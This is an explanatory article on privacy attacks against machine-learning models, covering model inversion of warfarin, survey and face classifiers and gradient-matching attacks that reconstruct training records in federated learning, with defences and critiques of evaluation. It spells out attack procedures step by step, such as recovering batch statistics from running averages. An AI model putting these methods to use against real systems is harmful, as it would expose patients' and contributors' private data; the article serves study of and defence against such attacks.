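# Model inversion and gradient leakage attacks that reconstruct private training data

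## What these attacks recover and what the attacker sees

Model inversion and gradient leakage are two families of attack on the privacy of training data, such as the photographs, sentences or patient records that developers use to build a machine-learning model. A model sometimes reveals much of this data, although developers often release the model and withhold the data on the assumption that the model reveals little. Model inversion uses a finished model and its outputs. Gradient leakage, also called gradient inversion, uses the numbers that participants send to a central server while they jointly train a model.

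### A classifier with three weights

Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a patient has a certain disease, using the patient's age (scaled to between 0 and 1) and smoking status (1 or 0). Each patient's row in the clinic's table is a training record, which contains these two facts and the correct answer, called the label.

A very small classifier multiplies each fact by a number, adds a third number, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

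$$p = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The adjustable numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are the model's weights (strictly, $b$ is a "bias", but the difference doesn't matter here). The output $p$ is the confidence score for "has the disease", and $1-p$ is the score for "does not". A face recogniser does the same thing on a larger scale, taking in thousands of pixel values and producing one score for each person it can name. Online services commonly return these scores along with the winning label. The attacks in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) use these scores.

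Suppose a smoker with scaled age 0.6 has the disease, and the weights start at 1, −0.5 and 0. The total is 0.1 and the confidence score is 0.525, barely better than a coin flip. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model was. Here it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score the model gave the right label, so the loss is about 0.64. It would be zero if $p$ were 1.

The gradient lists how the loss changes as each weight changes. For this classifier, with $y=1$ standing for "has the disease", it works out as

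$$\big((p-y)\,x_1,\ (p-y)\,x_2,\ (p-y)\big) = (-0.285,\ -0.475,\ -0.475)$$

The gradient's entries are negative, so raising the weights lowers the loss. Training moves each weight against its gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1 (far too big for real use, but easy to follow), the weights become 1.285, −0.025 and 0.475, and the score for this patient rises to 0.77.

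Dividing the first entry of that gradient by the third gives 0.6, the patient's age. The arithmetic is much harder for real networks, but gradient leakage exploits the same link between a gradient and the record that produced it.

In practice, a training step usually averages the gradient over a batch of records. If the batch also includes a healthy non-smoker of scaled age 0.2, whose gradient is (0.110, 0, 0.550), the average gradient for the two records is about (−0.088, −0.238, 0.037). Dividing the first component by the third, as before, now gives a number below −2, which matches neither person's age.

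### One round of federated learning

Federated learning runs this procedure on data that stays in many separate places. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private, or too bulky, to collect. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current weights.
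2. Each participant computes an update to those weights from its own records.
3. The participants send back their updates. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each in proportion to the number of records behind it, and begins again with the new weights.

The simplest kind of update is one gradient over all of a participant's records. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records and sends the gradient $g_k$, the server computes

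$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues call this FedSGD. It needs a great many rounds, and phones have slow connections, so they proposed an alternative, FedAvg, in which each participant takes several training steps on its own and then returns the resulting weights. That cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

After a single training step, the change in a participant's weights is the gradient times $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so a server that knows $\eta$ can recover the gradient by dividing by $-\eta$. After several steps, the change is $-\eta$ times a sum of gradients, and all but the first are computed at intermediate weights that the server never sees. A participant with 600 records that uses batches of 50 and makes 20 passes over the data takes 240 steps before it sends anything.

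McMahan and colleagues point out that a model update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and they expect it to contain much less. They note an exception in a footnote. If a model takes text as a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

### What the attacker holds

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which may be a confidence score for every label or, as with some spam filters, only the winning label. White-box access also lets the attacker inspect the model's weights and architecture. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) observe in their survey *SoK* that an app which runs a model on its users' phones gives any malicious user white-box access. Access can also fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture or the public model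 the developer started from.

In federated learning, the server has white-box access to the model and also receives each participant's update separately, unless something hides the individual updates. Researchers distinguish two ways the server's operator might abuse this position.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to infer the participants' data from what it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) states that such a server does not modify the model, the loss function or the participants' software. *GUIDE* (2025) says the server knows the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps, and can find similar public data for several tasks.

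A malicious server tampers with the model before sending it to clients so that the gradients they return reveal more. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) defines the threat as a server that can change the model's weights and biases but observes only the returned gradients.

*TIGER* (2026) treats the honest-but-curious server as the more realistic threat because participants who can audit the model or the protocol may catch malicious attacks, even though those attacks extract more. That defence works only if participants carry out the audit, which is a lot to expect of phone owners. An honest-but-curious server only reads the updates it receives, so, as *GUIDE* notes, participants have nothing to detect.

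Whatever access the attacker has, they also bring a prior, meaning everything they already know about the data. A prior can be as limited as the share of patients who smoke or as detailed as an image generator built from similar pictures. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another survey, distinguishes attackers who know only that a dataset contains human faces from attackers who have other images of the specific person.

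Secure aggregation changes what an attacker sees by using a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many participants' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic scheme in which each pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One participant adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it, so each update on its own looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel in the total. A server could then work out that somebody in the group had typed a given word, but not who.

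Differential privacy is a guarantee, which developers obtain by adding random noise, that limits how much any one record can change what they release. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, give the standard definition: a procedure $A$ satisfies $\epsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and for every possible output $y$,

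$$\Pr[A(S)=y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')=y]$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, swapping one person's record for another can make no output more than about 11% likelier.

### Three results that share a name

Wen and colleagues found no agreed definition of data reconstruction, and the literature applies the word to at least three quite different achievements.

Some attacks infer a missing attribute of a known person when the attacker already has most of that person's record. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, published by Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues in 2014, introduced the term "model inversion" for an attack of this sort. They used a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin, along with some demographic facts about a patient, to predict the patient's genetic markers. Many researchers now call this kind of attack attribute inference.

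Another kind of attack produces a class representative. The attacker starts from a label and searches for an input to which the model gives a high confidence score for that label. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020), in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, stress that the result need not be close to any particular training record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes it as an average of the features that characterise the class. In a face recogniser each label is one person, so the average looks like that person. When the same researchers inverted a classifier for ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, the images showed nothing recognisable. Wen and colleagues show images resembling random noise that a classifier assigns to the intended label with a score above 0.9, so a high score is poor evidence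 that an attack has recovered anything a person would recognise.

In the strictest sense, reconstruction means recovering an exact training record, such as a particular photograph or sentence. Gradient leakage attacks, such as the gradient-matching attack that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019, are designed to recover exact records. They have an advantage because a gradient may come from a handful of records, while a finished model reflects its whole training set. The US standards agency NIST (2025) accordingly says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that model inversion cannot directly reconstruct training data. But finished models are not always safe, and NIST also cites work that recovers training records from the weights of certain neural networks, and an attack that recovers one record when the attacker already knows all the others.

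The harms also differ, and researchers disagree most about the harm of inferring a missing attribute. If a study finds that people with some visible trait tend to carry a gene for a disease, anyone can guess that a stranger with the trait carries the gene, whether or not the stranger took part in the study. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* raises this objection to the warfarin attack, which was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Any model that captures a real pattern allows such inferences. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) similarly concludes that most attribute inference attacks fill in missing values from general patterns in the population, and that the risk is the same for people inside and outside the training set. According to *Synthetic Data* (2022), many privacy researchers no longer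 treat attribute inference as a privacy violation.

Someone seems to lose privacy when a stranger can guess their genetic marker or infidelity more accurately, even if the same guess would have been possible without their data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* cites the researcher Graham Cormode for the view that this should count as a privacy risk. In some cases, the risk does depend on whether a person's data was used in training. Fredrikson and colleagues, in their 2015 experiments on survey data, found a much higher risk for people whose answers were in the training set.

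Researchers disagree partly about which baseline to subtract from an attacker's success rate. If 80% of patients lack a marker, always answering "no" is right 80% of the time without using the model. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend measuring advantage, $(s-G)/(1-G)$, where $s$ is the attacker's success rate and $G$ is the rate achievable from prior knowledge alone. In this example, an attacker who is right 85% of the time has an advantage of 0.25. Yeom and colleagues instead compare success on people in the training data with success on the general population. An attack that only exploits a population-wide pattern can do well by Salem's measure and score zero by Yeom's. Salem's measure is therefore relevant to whether publishing the model exposes people, while Yeom's is relevant to whether contributing a record to the training data exposes them.

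When an attack recovers a class representative, the harm depends almost entirely on what the label stands for. The exposure is serious if the attacker gets a recognisable face attached to a name, but not if the result is an average airplane. Mehnaz and colleagues argue that even a well-trained classifier, which has captured the essence of each class without memorising individual records, will probably remain open to this kind of attack.

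Recovering an exact record exposes a particular contributor and everything in the record, including details irrelevant to the task, such as other people in a photograph. This makes it much harder to argue that the attacker learned only a fact about the population.

Two related attacks are easy to confuse with these. In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and tries to learn only whether it was in the training set, which can still be damaging when the training set consists of patients with one disease. In training-data extraction, the attacker prompts a generative model, such as a chatbot's language model, until it repeats memorised text. The private text appears in the model's ordinary output, so the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct it from scores or gradients.

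## Recovering attributes and faces from a model's outputs

### Guessing one missing attribute

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a linear model that predicts a patient's stable dose from these variants and from facts such as age, height, weight and race. Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some of these facts, and wants to learn a gene variant. VKORC1 comes in only three combinations in this data, so the attacker can run the model on each one and see which prediction is closest to the actual dose.

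Closeness alone would favour rare variants too much, so the attacker also counts how common each variant is. For every candidate value $v$ they compute

$$\text{err}\big(y,\ f(v, x_{\text{known}})\big) \times p(v)$$

and keep the $v$ with the largest result. Here $y$ is the actual dose, $f(v, x_{\text{known}})$ is the dose the model predicts, err is the likelihood of an error of that size, and $p(v)$ is the share of patients with that value. Researchers often publish these error statistics and shares alongside a model.

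Take an invented patient for whom the model predicts a dose of 30 with a certain variant and 40 without it. The patient's actual dose is 32, the model's errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a standard deviation of 5, and 30% of patients have the variant. The two products, leaving out a constant that cancels, are

$$e^{-2^2/50} \times 0.3 \approx 0.277 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-8^2/50} \times 0.7 \approx 0.195$$

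The variant's probability is 0.277/(0.277 + 0.195), or about 0.59, so the attacker guesses that the patient has it. If the actual dose were 34, the probability would drop to about 0.39 and the attacker would guess that the patient does not have it, even though 34 is still closer to 30 than to 40.

An attacker who is missing several attributes sums the products over every combination of the missing values, multiplying the base rates together as if the attributes were independent. Fredrikson and colleagues defend independence as the least biased assumption for someone who knows only the base rates. Jayaraman and Evans, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call it a very strong assumption and would replace $p(v)$ with the share of people with the same known attributes who have $v$.

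The researchers trained the model on 2,644 patients and held back another 853. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination is right 36% of the time, and the attack improved on that by up to 22 percentage points. Its accuracy was within about 5 points of that of a model trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common combination is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model did any better. The attack was 3 points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for those held back (the paper's introduction gives 4).

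### Two surveys with embarrassing questions

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues studied decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions and predict the most common answer among the training records that followed the same path. They downloaded two trees from BigML, a service where customers publish models. One was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak, which also asked respondents whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on the General Social Survey, a large survey of US residents, and the sensitive question was whether the respondent had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The tests covered 332 people from the steak survey and 16,127 from the General Social Survey.

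A black-box attacker can apply the warfarin method to the tree by replacing the bell curve with a table of how often the tree confuses one answer with another. A white-box attacker also knows how many training records followed each path. This attacker finds the paths that fit what they know about a person and weights each by its count.

In the results below, precision is the share of the attacker's "Yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of people with a true "Yes" whom the attacker found. All figures are percentages.

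| Strategy | Infidelity: accuracy | Precision | Recall | X-rated films: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4 | 100 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Black-box attack | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Always "No" | 82.9 | 0 | 0 | 82.0 | 0 | 0 |

On the steak survey, the white-box attacker identified about 12 of the roughly 57 people who had admitted cheating, and misidentified no one. On the larger survey, the same attack identified only about 20 of some 3,000 people.

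The paper's accuracy figures for the larger survey are inconsistent. It reports 80.3% for the attack and 82.0% for always guessing "No". But the attack never wrongly guessed "Yes", so it got every "No" right and can't have done worse than always guessing "No". The figures for the attack imply that about 80% of the answers were "No". If so, the attack beat the constant guess by less than a percentage point.

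BigML's trees were trained on every respondent's data, so these results describe people in the training data. To compare them with people outside it, the researchers trained 100 new trees on random halves of each survey. For people in the training half, the attack's precision was up to 70 percentage points higher and its recall up to 20 points higher.

They also found that putting the sensitive question at the top of the steak survey's decision tree defended against the attack. The attack was then only 1% more accurate than the baseline, and the tree was at its most accurate on its intended task.

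### The objection that this is ordinary statistics

Jayaraman and Evans cite *Statistical inference considered harmful*, a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the argument that inferring facts about people from population statistics is "science" and no threat to privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork make the same argument about census data. They suggest testing what a prediction is about by changing its input. A guess at someone's ethnicity from their name and neighbourhood may change when they move house, so the guess describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity.

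*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) scores the warfarin attack much as Yeom and colleagues would. It counts only the 3 points the attack gained on patients in the training data, and calls that gain negligible.

The decision-tree attack is much more harmful by that measure, because its gap between people inside and outside the training data was far larger. Jayaraman and Evans's experiments suggest that attacks don't generally produce such a gap. They trained neural networks on census data and Texas hospital records, then compared several black-box attacks with imputation, a statistical method that fills in a table's missing values from its other columns. The best attack was about as accurate as imputation. The other three did worse than always guessing the most common value in three out of four tests.

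Their own white-box attack, which looks for the neurons most correlated with the sensitive value, did better than imputation when the attacker had little data. The attacker had to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, 62% of imputation's choices were correct, compared with 64% of the white-box attack's. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%. But the attack worked equally well on people outside the training data. When the researchers deleted the roughly 39 most vulnerable records and retrained the network, about 23 of those people remained vulnerable.

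So contributing a record mattered a great deal for the trees and hardly at all for these networks. One likely reason is that a published tree gives an exact count for every path, and a count of only two or three people comes close to describing those individuals. Jayaraman and Evans add that withholding data protects people only when the risk comes from their own record.

### Reconstructing a face from a name

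Trying every possible value is hopeless for a photograph. The images in the 2015 face experiments had 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 1. Fredrikson and colleagues instead searched for the image $x$ that minimises

$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{label}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{label}}(x)$ is the confidence score for the target's name. They used gradient descent, the method that trains models, but with the roles reversed: the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels.

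1. Start from an image in which every pixel is zero.
2. Calculate how the cost $c$ would change with a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the cost: $x_i = x_{i-1} - 0.1\,\nabla c(x_{i-1})$.
4. Repeat up to 5,000 times, giving up early if the last 100 steps brought no improvement, and keep the best image.

The data came from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge and contained ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, with seven per person used for training and three for testing. The researchers attacked a softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, and two neural networks, one with a single hidden layer and one with two.

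Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then judged the results. A worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the person they thought matched or answered that the person wasn't there. The person in the reconstruction was among the five in 80% of tasks. In 10% of tasks, workers saw a real photograph instead of the reconstruction, which showed how well they could match faces.

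The softmax classifier gave the best likenesses. Workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall and identified the target in up to 87% of the tasks where the target was present, while random guessing would be right less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports nearly 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines these as workers who completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy, which partly explains their high score. The network with two hidden layers recognised faces most accurately of the three models and produced the blurriest reconstructions.

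With white-box access, reconstructing a face took 1.4 seconds for the softmax classifier, about 21 minutes for the network with one hidden layer and about 12 minutes for the other network. A black-box attacker has to estimate each pixel's effect by changing it slightly and querying the model again, which takes around 20,000 queries per step. This was still practical for the softmax classifier, at about a minute per face, but the researchers estimated that either network would take 50 to 80 days per face.

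The black-box attack depends on tiny differences between scores, which rounding can hide. When the softmax classifier's scores were rounded to multiples of 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and with multiples of 0.1 it produced no image. Rounding does nothing against an attacker with white-box access, and the researchers did not test whether a black-box attacker could adapt to it.

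Even a good likeness from this attack is only a class representative. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* notes that model inversion works the same way whether or not a record was in the training data, so it cannot show that a given photograph was used.

### Searching with an image generator

In larger networks, a search through raw pixels can end in noise that happens to get a high score. Later attacks avoid this by searching only among realistic images. The attacker takes an image generator $G$, trained on public photographs, which turns a list of numbers $w$ (its latent input) into a picture. The attacker then adjusts $w$ in place of the pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form:

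$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big(-\log P(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big)$$

$P(y \mid G(w))$ is the target model's confidence score for the name $y$, given the generated picture $G(w)$. The first term is the usual training loss, so minimising it pushes the picture towards the target person. $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalises pictures that look unlike the public photographs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

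Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for these attacks. Nearly all of them train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as successful if this classifier identifies it as the intended person. But a search that maximises a classifier's score can also find pictures that fool the classifier, and pictures that fool one classifier often fool another trained on the same data for the same task.

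Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not look like the target and passed them to the evaluators. In one setup, the evaluator accepted 89% of them, but it accepted under 1% of an equal number of real photographs of strangers, each labeled with a randomly chosen name.

They then re-examined 27 attack setups with a different evaluator, Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.0. It compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target to determine whether they showed the same person. The highest success rate by this measure was 79.93%.

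One setup used an attack called PPA against ResNet18, a common image classifier. Gemini classified about 28 out of 100 reconstructions as showing the right person. The usual evaluator accepted about 91, including about 65 of the 72 failures. Ho and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 90%, the share of failures that the evaluator accepted. About 71% of the reconstructions it accepted were failures.

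Gemini also makes mistakes. It wrongly accepted 4.41% of pairs of real photographs that showed different people. Its error rate was much higher on reconstructions. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three of them agreed. Gemini accepted 22.88% of those that the people had rejected. If its error rate was the same in the PPA setup, the true number of successes there would be nearer 8 than 28. This correction is rough because the sample mixed ten setups, but it suggests that even the lower success rates are too high. The usual evaluator's error rate is also uncertain. In a separate comparison that used human judgement as the reference, the evaluator accepted 43.7% of failures and Gemini accepted 15.1%.

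The choice of evaluator also changes how defences rank. With Gemini as the evaluator, the attack success rate against ResNet101, a larger classifier, was 28.7% without a defence. Freezing the early layers after training them on public data reduced it to 25.1%, and removing some of the network's shortcut connections reduced it to 19.5%. The usual evaluator ranked these two defences in the opposite order. A third defence, which alters the training labels, did best under both evaluators. It reduced the success rate measured with Gemini to 10.5%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.2%.

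Ho and colleagues also examined an attack that uses only the label with the highest confidence score. Rounding the scores offers little protection against such an attack, because rounding rarely changes which label scores highest.

The success of all these attacks depends heavily on the generator's training data. The LOMMA attack reached 79.8% against one network when the generator was trained on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that also supplied the private data. It reached 44.9% when the generator was trained on FFHQ, a separate collection of faces. Another attack, IFGMI, fell from 34.5% with FFHQ to 1.6% with MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art. The success rate with MetFaces was still 72.5% when measured with the usual evaluator. A high figure therefore applies only to an attacker who can find pictures very similar to the private ones.

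### Recovering actual training images from weights

In 2022 Haim and colleagues went beyond likenesses and recovered actual training images from the weights of small neural networks, without an image generator. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, they relied on a mathematical result about certain networks that train until they classify all their data correctly. Up to an overall scale, the final weights $\theta$ approach a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record near the boundary between the two classes:

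$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the record's label (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is a non-negative number that is zero for records far from the boundary. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images $x_i$ and numbers $\lambda_i$ that make the two sides agree.

Their networks distinguished only two classes, such as animals and vehicles, and were trained on a few hundred images. In 2023 Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to networks with more classes and to convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. They also found that weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made the training images easier to recover.

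## Recovering training data by matching gradients

Anyone who has both a model and a gradient can test a guess about the data used to compute that gradient, by computing the gradient the guess would produce and comparing the two. A federated-learning server has both the model and the gradients. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) turned this test into an attack called gradient matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the gradients agree. Later researchers have mostly refined this method.

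### From random numbers to a training record

The attacker knows the model $F$, its weights $W$ and the observed gradient $g$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy input $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and compute the dummy gradient, $g' = \partial \ell(F(x', W), y') / \partial W$, where $\ell$ is the loss.
3. Measure the squared distance between the two gradients, $D = \|g' - g\|^2$.
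4. Calculate how $D$ would change with each number in $x'$ and $y'$, and move those numbers a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when $D$ no longer falls.

Suppose a model multiplies a single number $x$ by a weight $w$, with no bias and with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $(wx-y)x$. If $w=1$ and the attacker knows that the label $y$ is 0, the gradient is $x^2$, so a true input of 3 gives a gradient of 9. The attacker then adjusts a guess $x'$ to minimise $D = (x'^2-9)^2$, whose slope is $4x'(x'^2-9)$. At a first guess of 1 the slope is −32, and a step size of 0.01 moves the guess to 1.32. The next step takes it to 1.70, and after eight steps it is 2.99.

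A first guess of −1 ends up at −3 instead of 3. The gradient there is also 9, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that the answer is wrong. Adding a bias to this model would distinguish the two inputs, because the bias's gradient would be 3 for the true input and −3 for the false one. Real networks usually have far more weights than a picture has pixels, and the additional gradients should also help rule out false inputs, but researchers still disagree about how much.

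### What the first attack recovered

Zhu and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces almost perfectly, with only a few stray pixels. They also attacked BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Words can't be changed in small steps, so the researchers adjusted the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and then looked up the nearest real word for each list. On three passages from the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they recovered nearly all of the text after 30 rounds of adjustment.

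Batches of images were harder to reconstruct than single images. Reordering a batch doesn't change its averaged gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good arrangements, and a search that adjusts all eight images at once tends to move between them instead of converging on one. Adjusting one image at a time helped, and the attack then took 270 iterations for one image, 602 for two, 1,173 for four and 2,711 for eight. Zhu and colleagues gave its limits as batches of 8 and images of 64×64 pixels.

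The networks were also unusually easy to attack. Step 4 differentiates the gradient, which is already a derivative, so the model has to be smooth. The researchers therefore replaced the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth sigmoid. They also removed strides, which make a network skip pixels to shrink an image. All the experiments used random, untrained weights, although the paper asserts that the attack can happen at any point in training.

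"Deep Leakage from Gradients" also tested defences that participants could apply to a gradient before sending it. Without a defence, the classifier was 76.3% accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy by three percentage points and didn't stop the attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but cut accuracy to 45.3%. Half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits rather than 32, didn't stop the attack. Converting the numbers to eight-bit integers did, but accuracy fell to 53.7%.

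The most effective defence was pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Once pruning removed more than about 20% of the entries, the recovered images were unrecognisable. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing compression methods already remove over 99% of entries without losing accuracy.

### Photographs and deeper networks

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) showed in *Inverting Gradients* how badly the first attack performs outside its original setting. They ran that attack and their own on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. The scores below are average peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), in decibels. PSNR compares two images pixel by pixel, and a higher score means a closer match.

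| Network | Squared distance, as in Zhu and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small and smooth, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small and smooth, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

Their attack replaces the squared distance with cosine distance,

$$1 - \frac{\langle g', g \rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g\|}$$

which compares only the directions of the two gradients. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has got, while its direction carries the information about the record. (This needs a model with many weights. In the one-weight example every non-zero guess gives a positive gradient, so cosine distance couldn't tell any of them apart.)

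"Inverting Gradients" adds a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images over noisy ones. To update the image, it gives the optimiser only the sign of the reconstruction loss's gradient with respect to each pixel. It assumes that the attacker already knows the label.

With these changes they recovered recognisable photographs from a trained ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing of the original, and those of a snake and a gecko each showed the animal twice. From the averaged gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images, they recovered only a few recognisable images.

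### Help that the attacker might not get

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the code for this attack gave the attacker the private batch's exact batch-normalisation statistics as well as the gradient. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each value and divide by a standard deviation. These statistics come from the current batch during training, and from fixed running averages afterwards. Participants have no need to share the private batch's statistics.

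Huang and colleagues tested the attack without giving the attacker the batch's statistics. Using the running averages instead produced poor images. Estimating the statistics during the search worked much better on a batch of 16 small images, although some detail was still lost. With a single ImageNet photograph, this method recovered nothing recognisable.

Reconstruction quality also dropped when the attacker had to recover the labels along with the images instead of being given them. An attacker can work out the label of a single image from the gradient of the network's last layers, and can do the same for a batch if every label is different. But a batch of 16 images from ten classes must contain repeats, and the method doesn't reveal how many images share a label.

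They also doubt that the pruning threshold from 2019 is safe, since Zhu and colleagues set it against a weaker attack. (They quote it as 70%, where the original paper has about 20%.)

### Tests on current models

Viktor Valadi and colleagues concluded in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (August 2025, since revised) that the attack mostly fails. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning software, and three of them co-wrote the paper on FEDn, a federated-learning framework. They therefore have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but university researchers have reached similar ones, and the attack code is public.

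The attacker in these tests is an honest-but-curious server working under very favorable conditions. In nearly every test, it knows the label and receives a gradient from a single image and a single training step.

They also strengthened the attack by recovering the batch statistics that Huang and colleagues had taken away, which an attacker can do when participants send their running averages to the server along with the gradient. By default, each new average is 90% the old one, which the server sent out, and 10% the current batch's value. Ten times the new average minus nine times the old therefore gives the batch's exact mean, and a similar calculation gives its variance.

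When an attack fails, either the gradient lacks the information or the search got stuck. To help tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues devised a probe that follows a straight line from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\, x^*$$

At points along the line, the probe compares a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step reduces the gradient mismatch more, a search that starts from noise is not particularly likely to move towards the true image. (The one-weight example fails in this way from a guess of −1, because moving towards 3 at first makes the match worse.) The score is the share of comparisons in which a random step does better, from 0 (best for the attacker) to 1 (worst). Because the probe requires the true image, it is useful to developers but not to attackers.

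The attack was used on three object detectors, which find and label the items in a photograph. The scores depend on whether the participant's normalisation layers use the current batch's statistics (training mode) or fixed ones (inference mode).

| Detector | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The full attacks agreed with the probe. In training mode, all three detectors gave only noise or faint colour. In inference mode, YOLOv8-nano leaked a faint but visible outline, and the other two leaked nothing. Developers don't normally train YOLOv8 in inference mode, so this leak is unlikely in practice. It was also easy to miss, because the mismatch varied by only about $10^{-10}$ along the whole line, and the attack produced a blank image with ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Limited precision may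 also have caused some of the failures in earlier studies.

Normalisation makes such a difference because the mean and standard deviation can be either computed from the layer's current input or fixed in advance. If a layer receives the values 1, 2 and 3 and normalises them with their own statistics, the output is about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The values 10, 20 and 30 give the same output, so later layers can't distinguish the two inputs. Changing any one value also changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every output, which makes the gradient a complicated function of the image the attacker is trying to recover. With a fixed mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the two inputs would give −1, 0, 1 and 8, 18, 28, and each value would affect only its own output.

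Whether the normalisation statistics are fixed doesn't fully explain which models leak. RetinaNet resisted the attack even with fixed statistics. A version of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution leaked in training mode, while the version that normalises afterwards did not. Valadi and colleagues describe these as patterns in the models they tested and don't claim that they are causes.

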